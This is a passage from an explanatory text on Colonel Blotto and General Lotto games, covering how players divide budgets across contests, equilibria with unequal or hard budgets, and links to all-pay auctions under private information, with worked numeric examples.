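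With more players, it matters what the others do. If each rival enters with probability 1 − q, entering adds

(v/k)(1 + q + q² + … + q^(k−2))

to a player's expected winnings. This amount is higher when the rivals are more likely to stay out, so players may have to randomise.

For example, suppose three players can each enter two of four contests, which are worth 4, 3, 3 and 3. In the symmetric equilibrium, each enters the first contest with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.4. Entering the first contest adds 4/3 × 1.2 = 1.6 to a player's expected winnings, and entering any other adds 3/3 × 1.6 = 1.6. The shadow price of an entry is 1.6, so each contest works like one with an entry fee of 1.6.

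The players still have to enter exactly two contests on every draw. They can do this by choosing one of these pairs:

| Probability | Contests entered |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 and 2 |
| 0.4 | 1 and 3 |
| 0.2 | 1 and 4 |
| 0.2 | 2 and 4 |

Such a coupling always exists if the probabilities add up to a whole number, as *Ordering and Inequalities for Mixtures on Risk Aggregation* (2020) proves for yes-or-no variables in general. To find one, we can place the contests end to end on a line, giving each a length equal to its probability of entry, so that a budget of m gives a line of length m. The player picks a random point in the first unit of the line, marks it and the points 1, 2, …, m − 1 units further along, and enters the contests where the marks fall. No contest is longer than 1, so no two marks fall in the same one, and the chance that a contest gets a mark equals its length. The table comes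 from applying this method to lengths of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4.

### When leftovers keep their value

A coupling also extends Kvasov's game, in which each unspent unit is worth 1 to the player who keeps it, from two equal players to k. Let each player have a hard budget of B. If no contest is worth more than V/k, there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each player spends

M = min(B, V/k).

No source seems to state this result for more than two players, but it follows from the coupling. Let each player draw bids as before and multiply them all by M, so that the total is always M. A bid of x in a contest worth v then wins with probability Vx/(kMv), as long as x is at most the highest bid, kMv/V. The bid is therefore worth Vx/(kM) on average, and its profit is

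x · (V/(kM) − 1).

Bids above kMv/V cost more without winning more often. If B is at least V/k, then M = V/k and every bid up to that amount breaks even, so no player can gain by changing their bids. If B is less than V/k, then M = B and each unit spent on bids up to that amount makes the same positive profit. Players then make the largest possible profit, V/k − B, by spending their whole budget, which they already do.

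In both cases, the full cost of a unit is 1 + λ = V/(kM). The implicit value of a contest is v/(1 + λ) = kMv/V, which is also the highest bid. The table shows what happens when each player has a budget of 3 and there are 12 contests worth 1 each.

| Players | Each player spends | All players spend | Shadow price | Highest bid | Each player's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
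| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1/3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

As more players join, total spending rises until it equals the value of the prizes. After that, each player saves part of their budget, and the contests work like all-pay auctions without budgets.

Players may spend different amounts in other equilibria. Suppose three players with budgets of 1.5 compete for three contests worth 1 each. In the symmetric equilibrium, each spends 1. In another equilibrium, two players use the hemisphere method to bid uniformly between 0 and 1 in every contest, spending 1.5 each, while the third spends nothing. If the third player bid x in a contest, they would win with probability x², so their expected winnings would be no more than their bid.

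Letting players keep unspent money can also make a coupling possible when one contest is worth more than V/k. Take the three players with contests worth 2, 1 and 1 again, but give each player a budget of 2. They now want to spend only 4/3 on average, and their highest bids are 2, 1 and 1. Each player can pick a random point (x, y, z) on the unit sphere and bid 2x², y² and z². The total is 1 + x², which never exceeds the budget of 2.

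The same is true for any number of players if B is at least V/k and at least the value of the largest contest. We can again deduce this from Wang and Wang's theorem. The player saves s = B − V/k on average. We add two imaginary bids, each uniform between 0 and s, so that the averages of all the bids add up to B. No bid, real or imaginary, can exceed B, so the theorem gives a coupling in which the bids always add up to B. The player makes only the real bids and keeps the rest of the budget.

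## What happens when many players have unequal budgets?

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a budget of 1, Carol has only 1/2, and they compete in a single contest worth 1. Each player's bid has to stay within budget only on average, so this is a General Lotto game. In equilibrium, Carol bids zero about 74% of the time and otherwise bids between 1.36 and 2.5. Alice and Bob spread their bids over the whole range from 0 to 2.5. They each win 40% of the time and Carol wins 20%, so all three win in proportion to their budgets.

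Liu and colleagues solve this kind of game for any number of players. Their existence proof uses bids on ever finer grids. It also needs a cap on bids, set far above every budget, because the Lotto game has no upper limit. The cap does not affect the equilibrium because nobody bids near it. Much lower bids win fairly often. A bid of three times the largest budget beats any one rival at least two thirds of the time, since a rival's budget lets it bid that high at most a third of the time.

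### The shape of the equilibrium

In a single contest, all players have the same top bid, however small their budgets. At least two players, including the richest, spread their bids over the whole range from zero to that bid. Each poorer player bids zero with positive probability and otherwise bids above a threshold, which is higher for players with smaller budgets.

In the example, Alice and Bob use F(x) = x/1.84 for bids up to 1.36 and F(x) = √(x/2.5) above that. Carol also uses √(x/2.5) above 1.36 but makes no positive bids below it. If Alice bids x above 1.36, she beats each rival with probability √(x/2.5), so she wins with probability x/2.5. If she bids x below 1.36, she beats Bob with probability x/1.84 and Carol with probability 0.74, so she again wins with probability x/2.5. Each unit she spends therefore adds 0.4 to her chance of winning, whether she bids above or below 1.36.

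Carol does worse with low bids because she must beat both Alice and Bob. A bid of 1 wins only 29% of the time. If she instead bid 2 half the time and 0 the other half, she would spend the same on average and win 40% of the time.

The same effect explains why Carol doesn't stop below the others' top bid. If she never bid more than 2 but Alice and Bob did, Alice would only have to beat Bob when she bid above 2. Bob's F(x) would then have to rise in proportion to x to keep Alice indifferent, and Alice's would have to do the same to keep Bob indifferent. Carol would have to beat both, so above 2 her chance of winning would rise with the square of her bid. Bids slightly above 2 would therefore win more per unit than a bid of 2, and she would want to bid higher.

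### Why winnings match budget shares

Let L be the top bid, which always wins. If a player's chance of winning is proportional to the bid, a bid of x wins with probability x/L, and a player with a budget of Bᵢ wins with probability Bᵢ/L. These probabilities add up to 1 across the players, so L is the sum of all the budgets. Each player's chance of winning is therefore their share of the total budget, as in a raffle where each unit of budget buys one ticket.

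This argument works whenever at least two players share the largest budget. It could fail only if one player, say Alice, sometimes won with a bid close to zero, and at most one player can be in that position. Alice would then be more likely to win with any given bid below the top bid than any other player, say Bob, would be with the same bid. They face the same other rivals, so Bob must bid below that amount more often than Alice does. Alice would therefore spend more on average than Bob or any other player. This is impossible if another player has the same budget as she does.

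We can now find Carol's bids. If she used √(x/L) over the whole range, she would spend L/3 on average. If she bids zero with probability p instead of making the lowest bids, she saves a fraction p³ of that amount. Her budget therefore requires

(L/3)(1 − p³) = 1/2.

Since L is 2.5, p³ is 0.4 and p is about 0.74. Her threshold is p²L, or about 1.36. The table shows how the equilibrium changes with Carol's budget when Alice's and Bob's budgets stay at 1 each.

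| Carol's budget | Top bid | Carol bids zero | Carol's threshold | Carol wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.01 | 99.5% | 1.99 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 95% | 1.89 | 4.8% |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 87% | 1.72 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 74% | 1.36 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 2.75 | 57% | 0.88 | 27% |
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 0 | 33% |

With a very small budget, Carol almost always bids zero, but her few positive bids are close to the top.

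Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if at least two players share the largest budget. They start with the player who has the smallest budget, which determines how everyone bids near the top of the range of bids. The difference between that budget and the next smallest then determines the bids in the range below, and so on down to zero.

### How budgets choose among auction equilibria

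In Alice, Bob and Carol's game, an extra unit of budget adds 0.4 to each player's chance of winning, so all three have a shadow price of 0.4. Their implicit prize value is 1/0.4 = 2.5, which is also the top bid. The matching all-pay auction therefore has three bidders who value the prize equally.

That auction has a continuum of equilibria, because one bidder's threshold can be anywhere from 0 to 2.5. As the threshold rises, the bidder's average bid falls from 0.83 to 0. The bidder breaks even at every threshold and so is indifferent among them. In the Lotto game, however, Carol has to spend exactly 1/2, which happens only at a threshold of 1.36.

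With more players, the ratios of the budgets determine several thresholds at once, and the sum of the budgets determines the scale of the bids. In the earlier auction with four bidders who value the prize at 1, two bidders had thresholds of 0.2 and 0.512, and the average bids were about 0.30, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15. If four Lotto players have these averages as their budgets, their only equilibrium is to bid the same way as in that auction.

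A small budget therefore has a different effect from a low valuation. In an auction with values of 8/3, 2 and 1.9, the third bidder always bids zero, because no bid is worth its cost. Carol does bid, because she has no other use for her budget. If Alice and Bob ignored her, they would bid uniformly between 0 and 2, and she could win 25% of the time by bidding 2 that often. Instead, they bid up to 2.5, which reduces her chance of winning to 20%.

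### When one player is the richest

If one player has a larger budget than everyone else, all the others sometimes bid zero. When they all do so at once, the richest player wins even with a tiny bid. In the matching all-pay auction, the richest player has the highest implicit prize value, and the others are tied for second, with implicit values equal to the top bid.

For example, suppose three players have budgets of 5, 3 and 3. Let s be the probability that each of the two weaker players bids zero. A bid of x by the strong player must win with probability

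s² + (1 − s²)x/L,

since it wins with probability s² when x is close to zero and with certainty when x is L. Each weaker player's F(x) is the square root of this expression. A weaker player's bid of x wins with probability x/L, so the strong player's F(x) is x/L divided by a weaker player's F(x). Working out the average bids gives the ratio of the strong player's budget to a weaker player's:

(1 + 2s + 3s²) / ((1 − s²)(1 + 2s)).

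This ratio rises steadily from 1, without limit, as s goes from 0 to 1. Each set of budgets of this kind therefore fits exactly one value of s, and the equilibrium is unique. For budgets of 5, 3 and 3, s is about 0.45 and the top bid is about 12.55. Liu and colleagues give equations for the general case with a single richest player, but they prove uniqueness only when players tie for the largest budget.

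The strong player wins 52% of the time with 45% of the total budget, while each weaker player wins 24% of the time with 27% of it. A single richest player always wins more than their budget share. Everyone else wins with probability Bᵢ/L, as before, but the richest player wins with probability greater than B₁/L because of the wins with tiny bids. Since the probabilities add up to 1, L must exceed the sum of the budgets, so the others win less than their budget shares.

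### Two contests with budgets of 10, 6 and 6

With several contests, one equilibrium is for players to divide their budgets in proportion to the contests' values and use the single-contest equilibrium in each one, with bids scaled in the same proportion. An extra unit of budget then adds the same amount to a player's expected winnings in every contest. Other divisions can also be equilibria.

Liu and colleagues give an example with two contests worth 1 each and three players with budgets of 10, 6 and 6. The strong player spends 5 on average in each contest. In one equilibrium, each weaker player spends 3 in each contest. In another, one weaker player spends 4 in the first contest and 2 in the second, while the other does the reverse.

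More extreme divisions are possible, up to 5 and 1. The two contests are mirror images, so they have the same top bid, and an extra unit is worth the same in both. A weaker player who spent more than 5 in one contest would be the biggest spender there and would sometimes win it with a tiny bid. An extra unit would then add more in the other contest, so the player would move some budget there.

The table shows three of these equilibria. Each weaker player's implicit prize value equals the top bid.

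| Each weaker player's spending | Top bid | Strong player's implicit prize value | Both weaker players bid zero in a given contest | Contests the strong player wins | Contests each weaker player wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 12.55 | 15.81 | 21% | 1.04 | 0.48 |
| 4 and 2 | 11.92 | 13.76 | 13% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 5 and 1 | 11 | 11 | 0% | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The strong player does best when the weaker players split their budgets evenly between the contests. Each weaker player then bids zero 45% of the time in each contest, so the strong player is unopposed there about 20% of the time. If each weaker player instead spends 4 in one contest and 2 in the other, and they favour different contests, the strong player is unopposed only 13% of the time. In each contest, the player spending 4 bids zero 17% of the time and the player spending 2 does so 78% of the time. If they split their budgets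 5 and 1, the player spending 5 in a contest matches the strong player's spending there and almost never bids zero.

The weaker players would both gain by specialising in different contests, but the rules don't determine which contest each should choose or how far to specialise. Kovenock and Roberson found this problem with two players only when the players disagreed about the contests' values, but with three players the winnings can differ even when everyone agrees on those values.

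However, the winnings cannot differ if the two largest budgets are equal and the players agree on the values. The player with the lowest shadow price has the highest implicit prize value in every contest. If only one player had the lowest shadow price, they would spend more than anyone else in every contest and so would need a larger budget than anyone else. Since the two largest budgets are equal, at least two players must share the lowest shadow price. Everyone else must share it too, because a player with a higher one would stay out of every contest and waste their budget.

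Each contest then matches an auction between equal bidders, whose bids add up, on average, to the implicit prize value. So if V is the total value of the contests, the shadow price is V divided by the sum of the budgets. In every equilibrium, each player wins a share of V equal to their share of the total budget, although the bids can differ between equilibria.

### How many contests does each player enter?

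Players who disagree about the values tend to enter fewer contests, where entering a contest means sometimes making a positive bid there. Liu and colleagues prove that at most three players can enter both of any two given contests if, for every pair of contests, no two players have the same ratio of values. This condition is almost certain to hold when the values are drawn at random from continuous distributions.

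The proof uses the implicit prize values. A player who enters a contest must have an implicit value equal to the top bid there, unless they are the one player with a higher implicit value. Suppose player i enters contests 1 and 2 and has the higher value in neither. Then

vᵢ₁/λᵢ = L₁ and vᵢ₂/λᵢ = L₂, so vᵢ₁/vᵢ₂ = L₁/L₂.

The right-hand side is the same for everyone, so only one player can satisfy this equation. Contests 1 and 2 can each have one more player with a higher implicit value, which makes three players in total.

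In a single all-pay auction, a third bidder takes part only if several values are equal. In the Lotto game, the shadow prices adjust to create these ties. But each player has only one shadow price for all contests, so a tie in one contest usually rules out a tie in another.

Five contests form ten pairs, and at most three players can enter both contests in any pair. So at most 30 players can enter more than one contest. If there are 100 players, at least 70 enter exactly one.

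Liu and colleagues also bound the average number of contests that each player enters. With k players and n contests, the average is less than 1 + n√(3/k), which approaches 1 as the number of players grows and the number of contests stays fixed. If there are n² players, the average is less than 1 + √3, or about 2.73, however many contests there are. With only three players, the bound is n + 1, so it doesn't rule out every player entering every contest.

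A small example has four players with budgets of 1 and two contests:

| Player | Value of contest 1 | Value of contest 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 4 |

In one equilibrium, A and B compete only for contest 1 and C and D only for contest 2, all bidding uniformly between 0 and 2. B wins 1.5 on average for each unit spent in contest 1. In contest 2, B would have to beat both C and D, so a bid of x would win with probability x²/4, and B would win at most 0.5 on average per unit. The other players stay in their favourite contests for the same reason. If all four players valued the contests equally, there would also be an equilibrium in which they all enter both.

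### When the budgets are hard

Some of these equilibria are also equilibria when budgets are hard. As before, each player then needs a coupling of their bids that always adds up to their budget, so no player can enter a contest where the top bid exceeds their budget.

This condition is stricter when budgets are unequal, because weak players have the same top bid as strong ones. In the example with budgets of 10, 6 and 6, the top bids of 12.55 and 11.92 exceed even the strong player's budget. If the two largest budgets are equal and everyone divides their budget in proportion to the contests' values, no contest's share of the total value can exceed the weakest player's share of the total budget. For budgets of 1, 1 and 1/2, no contest can be worth more than a fifth of the total, so there must be at least five contests.

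Wang and Wang's theorem on constant sums applies to the players who bid over the whole range, because the density of their positive bids never increases. If these players also bid zero with positive probability, we can first replace the zeros with bids very close to zero and then take a limit. Perchet and colleagues used a similar step for two players.

This is enough to solve games with one strong player and any number of equal weaker ones, provided they agree on the values. The weaker players then have no thresholds above zero. If everyone divides their budget in proportion to the contests' values, the Lotto bids also give a Blotto equilibrium exactly when no top bid exceeds the weaker players' budget. No source seems to state this result, but it follows from Wang and Wang's theorem. For example, suppose players with budgets of 10, 6 and 6 compete in equal contests. With four contests,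 the top bid is 6.28, which is more than a weaker player's whole budget, so the Lotto bids don't give a Blotto equilibrium. With five, the top bid is 5.02, so they do. The strong player then wins 2.61 of the five contests on average, and each weaker player wins about 1.2.

### The gap in a weak player's bids

A player with a threshold never makes a positive bid below it, and this gap can make a coupling impossible. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol have budgets of 1, 1 and 1/2, and each divides their budget equally, on average, among five equal contests. The top bid in each contest is then 0.5, which is Carol's whole budget, and her threshold is about 0.27. She has no coupling, because she can't use exactly her whole budget with either one positive bid or more. One bid would have to be exactly 0.5, but the Lotto marginals give any particular positive bid zero probability. Two or more would add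 up to at least about 0.54, which is more than she has.

With ten contests, the top bid is 0.25. Carol must make at least three positive bids on every draw, because two could use up her budget only if both were exactly 0.25. But under her Lotto marginals, she makes only 2.63 positive bids on average, so no coupling exists. Similar arguments rule out a coupling for every number of contests from five to eleven, and for fifteen.

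For other numbers, the known criteria do not settle the question. *Current Open Questions in Complete Mixability* (Wang, 2014) lists the main ones, which cover distributions whose density is monotone, concave, symmetric around a single peak, or above a minimum level over the whole range, among others. A distribution with an atom at zero and then a gap satisfies none of them.

In the game with five contests, suppose each contest is worth 1. Carol can avoid the gap by entering only contests 1, 2 and 3. She picks a random point (x, y, z) on the unit sphere and bids x²/2, y²/2 and z²/2, which always add up to 1/2. Alice and Bob each do the same with half of their budget, drawing their own points independently. They each split the other half at random between contests 4 and 5, so each of those bids is uniform between 0 and 1/2.

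In contests 1, 2 and 3, a bid of x up to 1/2 beats each rival with probability √(2x), so it wins the contest with probability 2x. In contests 4 and 5, Alice and Bob face only each other, and a bid of x again wins with probability 2x. If Carol entered one of those, she would have to beat both of them, and her bid would win with probability 4x², which is no more than 2x. So nobody can win more than two contests on average per unit of budget. Alice and Bob each win two contests on average and Carol wins one, which is the most their budgets allow.

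These strategies are an equilibrium with either hard or average budgets. Because the two largest budgets are equal, the strategies give the same winnings as the Lotto equilibrium in which Carol enters all five contests. However, only the version without a gap fits her hard budget. With ten contests, Carol can enter six in the same way, using the sphere construction for more than three contests.

### When no Lotto equilibrium fits

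If players value the contests differently, entering fewer contests can make hard budgets more difficult to satisfy. In Blotto, a player who enters only one contest must bid their whole budget there on every draw, but under the Lotto marginals any exact positive bid has probability zero. So a Lotto equilibrium in which someone enters only one contest can't be a Blotto equilibrium.

If the players' ratios of values all differ, at most 3n(n − 1)/2 players can enter more than one of the n contests. With more players than this, every Lotto equilibrium has at least one player who enters only one contest, and none of these equilibria satisfies hard budgets. Four players are enough for this to happen with two contests, and 31 are enough with five.

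The Blotto game can still have an equilibrium of its own. In the example with players A, B, C and D, A and B can both put their whole budgets into contest 1, and C and D can put theirs into contest 2. Each contest ends in a tie, so B wins 1.5 on average. If B moved its whole budget to contest 2, it would get only a third of a contest worth 1. If B divided its budget, it would lose both contests. A, C and D have no reason to move either. But if budgets had to hold only on average, B could bid slightly more than 1 in contest 1 almost all the time and win it almost every time.

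Boix-Adserà and colleagues cite a general theorem by Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin to show that an equilibrium exists for any budgets. However, Bichler and Ghosh note that the conditions of the theorems cited for this purpose can fail, even with two players. One difficulty, with two players or many, is that a player may want to bid just above a rival's whole budget. It is therefore unclear whether every game with unequal hard budgets has an exact equilibrium when tied players share the prize equally.

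If budgets consist of indivisible units, each player has a finite number of possible allocations, so John Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium for any budgets and values. Finding even an approximate equilibrium can be hard, as it can with equal budgets. But Bichler and Ghosh also showed that this problem is in the class PPAD, so it is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game.

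## What changes when budgets or valuations are private?

When players know each other's budgets and valuations, they usually have to randomise, because rivals could beat any bid they can predict. Private information can make a player's bid unpredictable even if the player doesn't randomise. Suppose Alice always bids 0.32 when a prize is worth 0.8 to her, and bids less when it is worth less to her. Even if Bob knows this rule, if he doesn't know what the prize is worth to her, he faces a range of possible bids, just as if she had drawn one at random.

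When budgets or valuations are private, an equilibrium is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Each player has a rule that turns their private information into bids, and no player can gain by departing from their own rule, whatever their information is.

### One auction with private values

Suppose k bidders compete for one prize. Each bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and only that bidder knows it. The University of Edinburgh's *AGTA Tutorial 8* (2026) gives the symmetric equilibrium, in which a bidder with value v bids

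((k − 1)/k) · vᵏ.

With two bidders this is v²/2, the rule Alice uses above. To check it, suppose a bidder with value v makes the bid meant for value z. They win with probability zᵏ⁻¹, so their expected payoff is v · zᵏ⁻¹ − ((k − 1)/k) · zᵏ. This rises with z until z reaches v and then falls, so the bid meant for v is best.

With known and equal values, every bid in a range is equally good. Here each bidder has a single best bid, at which a small increase in the bid raises the expected prize by the same amount. A bidder with value v also makes an average profit of vᵏ/k, and the bids add up to only (k − 1)/(k + 1) on average.

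The equilibrium with private values approaches the equilibrium with known values as uncertainty about the values shrinks. In *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, Amann and Leininger (1996) consider two bidders whose values are each at most v with probability vᵐ, for v between 0 and 1. As m grows, both values become almost certain to be close to 1.

| m | Average value | Median bid | Average total of the bids |
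|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Values known to be 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

As the private differences in valuation shrink, the bids approach the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 that two bidders use when both are known to value the prize at 1. John Harsanyi proved in 1973 that mixed equilibria can generally be understood as the limit of fixed rules that depend on small pieces of private information.

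### Two players and three contests

In a Blotto game, the rule must also keep a player's total bid within the budget, whatever their valuations are. Kovenock and Roberson gave an example in *A Blotto Game with Multi-Dimensional Incomplete Information*. Alice and Bob each have a budget of 1 for three contests. Each player's three valuations are the coordinates of their own random point on the part of the unit sphere where no coordinate is negative. The squares of a player's valuations therefore add up to 1, and in equilibrium each player bids the square of their valuation in every contest.

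If Alice values the contests at 6/7, 3/7 and 2/7, for example, she bids about 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08.

Each coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1, so a bid of x beats Bob's squared valuation with probability √x. In a contest worth v to her, Alice wins v√x on average, and

v√x ≤ v²/2 + x/2,

with equality only when x = v². Over the three contests, the v² terms add up to 1 and her bids to at most 1, so she can't win more than 1 on average. She wins exactly that by bidding her squared valuations. With the valuations above, she would win 0.91 by dividing her budget equally and 0.86 by putting it all into her favourite contest.

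The coefficient of x is her shadow price, 1/2, so a contest worth v to her has an implicit prize value of 2v, which is uniform between 0 and 2. In a single auction between two bidders whose values are uniform between 0 and 2, a bidder with value w bids w²/4. Setting w = 2v gives v², so each contest matches a private-value auction exactly.

Alice's valuations are not independent, since a high one limits how high the other two can be. This dependence doesn't affect Bob, because only the marginal distributions matter to him, but it keeps Alice within her budget. The assumed joint distribution of the valuations provides the coupling that players would otherwise have to construct.

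### More players

Ewerhart and Kovenock (2021), in *A Class of N-Player Colonel Blotto Games with Multidimensional Private Information*, extend the example to k players with equal budgets and n contests, where n is at least k + 1. Let

p = (n − 1)/(n − k).

To draw a player's valuations, we take n random shares that add up to 1, from a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1/(n − 1), and raise each share to the power 1/p. Each player draws independently. In equilibrium, a player with a budget of 1 bids vᵖ in a contest they value at v. These bids equal the original shares, so they always add up to 1.

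With three players and four contests, p is 3. Each valuation is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the cubes of a player's four valuations add up to 1. In each contest, a player bids the cube of their valuation. The table shows one possible draw.

| Valuation | Bid | Chance of winning | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.512 | 64% | 0.512 |
| 0.70 | 0.343 | 49% | 0.343 |
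| 0.50 | 0.125 | 25% | 0.125 |
| 0.27 | 0.020 | 7% | 0.020 |

A bid of x beats one rival with probability x^(1/3) and both rivals with probability x^(2/3). In a contest worth v, expected winnings therefore rise at a rate of (2/3) · v/x^(1/3) per unit bid. At x = v³ this rate is 2/3 in every contest, so the player can't gain by moving budget from one contest to another.

In general the shadow price is (k − 1)/(n − 1), and it is the same whatever valuations a player draws. Ewerhart and Kovenock mention only "a certain similarity" to the single all-pay auction, but the match is exact. Kang and Unwin (2020), in *All-Pay Auctions with Different Forfeits*, restate a general formula for the symmetric equilibrium of that auction, due to Vijay Krishna and John Morgan. With independent private values, a bidder with value w bids

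∫₀ʷ t dG(t),

where G(t) is the chance that all rivals have values below t. If we divide Ewerhart and Kovenock's valuations by the shadow price and put the results into this formula, it gives vᵖ for any number of players their theorem allows.

Every player expects to win 1 in total, whatever their valuations. Each contest goes to the player who values it most, but this depends on all players having valuations of the same overall size. As before, doubling all of a player's valuations does not change their bids, so Ewerhart and Kovenock can multiply each player's valuations by a random factor and let players bid in proportion to vᵖ. With two players and three contests, for instance, the valuations could be the absolute values of independent normal random numbers.

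Suppose that in this version Alice values three contests at 6, 3 and 2 and Bob values them at 2, 2 and 1. Alice bids 0.73, 0.18 and 0.08, and Bob bids 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. Bob wins the last two contests even though Alice values both more. His implicit prize values there are higher because each player's values are divided by their shadow price, which is 3.5 for Alice and 1.5 for Bob. The match with auctions still holds, but the winner of a contest is no longer always the player who values it most.

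### Why the number of contests matters

In Ewerhart and Kovenock's equilibrium with k players and n contests, a bid of x beats all k − 1 rivals with probability x^((k−1)/(n−1)). If there are more contests than players, this exponent is below 1, so each extra unit bid in a contest raises the chance of winning it by less than the one before, and players spread their budgets. If k and n are equal, each extra unit raises the chance by the same amount, and a player who values one contest most would put everything there. The same bids are then an equilibrium only if each player values all the contests equally, as in the complete-information game with k players and k equal contests.

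When players greatly outnumber contests, Ewerhart and Kovenock find a different equilibrium, in which all players put their whole budget into their favourite contest. It needs only weak assumptions about valuations: a player's favourite is equally likely to be any of the contests, and no two contests are worth exactly the same to them. More precisely, the distribution of valuations must treat all contests alike. The equilibrium is then guaranteed if

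(1 − 1/n)^(k−1) ≤ 1/k.

The left-hand side is the chance that no rival chooses a given contest. When this chance is low, a player gains little by spreading small bids over contests that others might have left empty. Two contests require at least two players, three require five, and four require nine. Neither result covers three players with three contests.

This equilibrium doesn't match separate auctions, because players often tie at 1 and only the hard budget stops them from bidding more.

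### Unequal budgets and networks

Ewerhart and Kovenock give a two-player example with unequal budgets, but do not solve the general case. Suppose there are three contests, one player has 2.8 units and the other has 1, and the distribution of valuations again treats the contests alike. The richer player bids 1.01 in each of their two favourite contests and 0.78 in the third. The poorer player bids everything in their own favourite and wins it only if it is the richer player's least favourite, which happens a third of the time.

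With known valuations, the richer player would have to choose at random which contest to defend weakly. Here their private valuations determine the choice, and they give up the contest they value least. As in the complete-information games with very unequal budgets, the equilibrium relies on the poorer player being unable to bid more than 1, so it has no counterpart in auctions without a bid limit.

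The equal-budget result extends to networks in which each player competes in only some of the contests. Ewerhart and Kovenock give the example of a cube whose six faces are the players and whose eight corners are the contests. Each player competes at the four corners of its face, against two rivals at each corner. Players bid their cubed valuations, as in the three-player game. Meeting the same rival at more than one corner makes no difference.

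### Private budgets

In *A Blotto game with Incomplete Information*, Adamo and Matros (2009) assume instead that all players agree on the values of the contests, but each player knows only their own budget. The k players' budgets are drawn independently from the same distribution between 0 and 1. Let F(x) be the chance that a budget is at most x, and let G(x) = F(x)ᵏ⁻¹ be the chance that all of a player's rivals have at most x. The contest values vⱼ sum to 1.

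If G is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as x rises, there is exactly one symmetric equilibrium in which richer players bid more in every contest. A player with budget x bids vⱼx in contest j, so every player enters every contest and divides their budget in proportion to the values, without randomising. The richest player wins every contest, and a player with budget x expects to win G(x).

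A bid of y in contest j beats rivals whose budgets are below y/vⱼ, so it wins vⱼG(y/vⱼ) on average. An extra unit adds G′(y/vⱼ), which is the same in every contest if the bids are proportional to the values. Because G is concave, this division is the best one.

The link with auctions holds here too, although Adamo and Matros do not derive it. The shadow price of a player with budget x is G′(x), so their implicit prize value in contest j is vⱼ/G′(x). If G′ falls steadily as x rises, richer players have higher implicit values. A private budget then works like a private value, and the general formula for the auction gives

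∫₀ˣ (vⱼ/G′(t)) dG(t) = ∫₀ˣ vⱼ dt = vⱼx,

which is the equilibrium bid.

If G became steeper instead, richer players would have lower implicit values, yet the rule would require them to bid more. Adamo and Matros illustrate this problem using F(x) = x^(2/3) and two contests worth 0.75 and 0.25. With two players, G(x) = x^(2/3) is concave, and a player with a budget of 0.8 bids 0.6 and 0.2, winning 0.86 on average. With three players, G(x) = x^(4/3) is convex. The same bids would win 0.74 on average, but the player could bid 0.75 in the first contest, win it for certain, and expect 0.78 in total. For any distribution of budgets, the condition fails once there are enough players.

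In the borderline case, G is a straight line. With two players, this happens when budgets are uniform between 0 and 1. All players then have the same shadow price and the same implicit value, so each contest matches an auction with known values. Each player's bid in contest j is uniform between 0 and vⱼ, as in the General Lotto game where both players have an average budget of 1/2. A rival can't tell whether a player's bids vary because the player randomizes or because the budget is random.

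A private budget has a different effect when there is only one prize, because it limits the bid without giving the money another use. Kotowski and Li (2013) study all-pay auctions in which both valuations and budgets are private, and find that budget limits lead bidders with large budgets and intermediate valuations to bid more aggressively.

### When only one player has private information

The link is only partial when one player's budget is public and the other's is private. *A General Lotto game with asymmetric budget uncertainty* (Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues, 2021) solves this game for two players when the private budget can be either high or low. In every row of the table, the contests are worth 1 in total, player B has an average budget of 1, and player A's budget is equally likely to be high or low, with an average of 1.5.

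| A's high budget | A's low budget | A's expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.42 |

With one contest and a known budget of 1.5, A would bid uniformly between 0 and 3. If A's budget is instead 2 or 1, with equal probability, A can produce the same overall distribution by bidding high more often when rich and low more often when poor. Both budgets then have the same shadow price, and the game matches an ordinary auction with known values. This works as long as the low budget is at least a third of the high one, because in the most extreme split, A makes all the bids above 1.5 when rich and all those below 1.5 when poor, which average 2.25 and 0.75.

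If A's budget is either 2.5 or 0.5, A can't spread the bids this way. A unit is now worth more to A when the budget is 0.5, so in the matching auction A's cost per unit is private and can be high or low. Paarporn and colleagues note that replacing the budgets with such costs turns the game into n separate all-pay auctions, which other economists had already solved. But Paarporn and colleagues divide the possible budgets into five regions, and those solutions cover only one. They had to solve the other four by different methods.

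In two of these regions, the high budget is so large that A always wins with it. For example, A's budget might be either 4 or 1. With 1, A bids uniformly between 0 and 2, as B always does. With 4, A bids uniformly between 2 and 4, spending 3 on average and leaving the rest unused. If A bid 2 every time with the high budget, A would win just as often against B's current bids, but B could then beat A at either budget by bidding slightly more than 2. A bidder who had to pay for their bids would never go above 2, since B never does, so no positive price per unit can reproduce A's bids.

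An earlier paper by the same group, *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019), studies a game in which one player knows the contests' values and the other knows only how likely each possibility is. In its example with two contests, knowing the values helps most when the informed player's budget is small.
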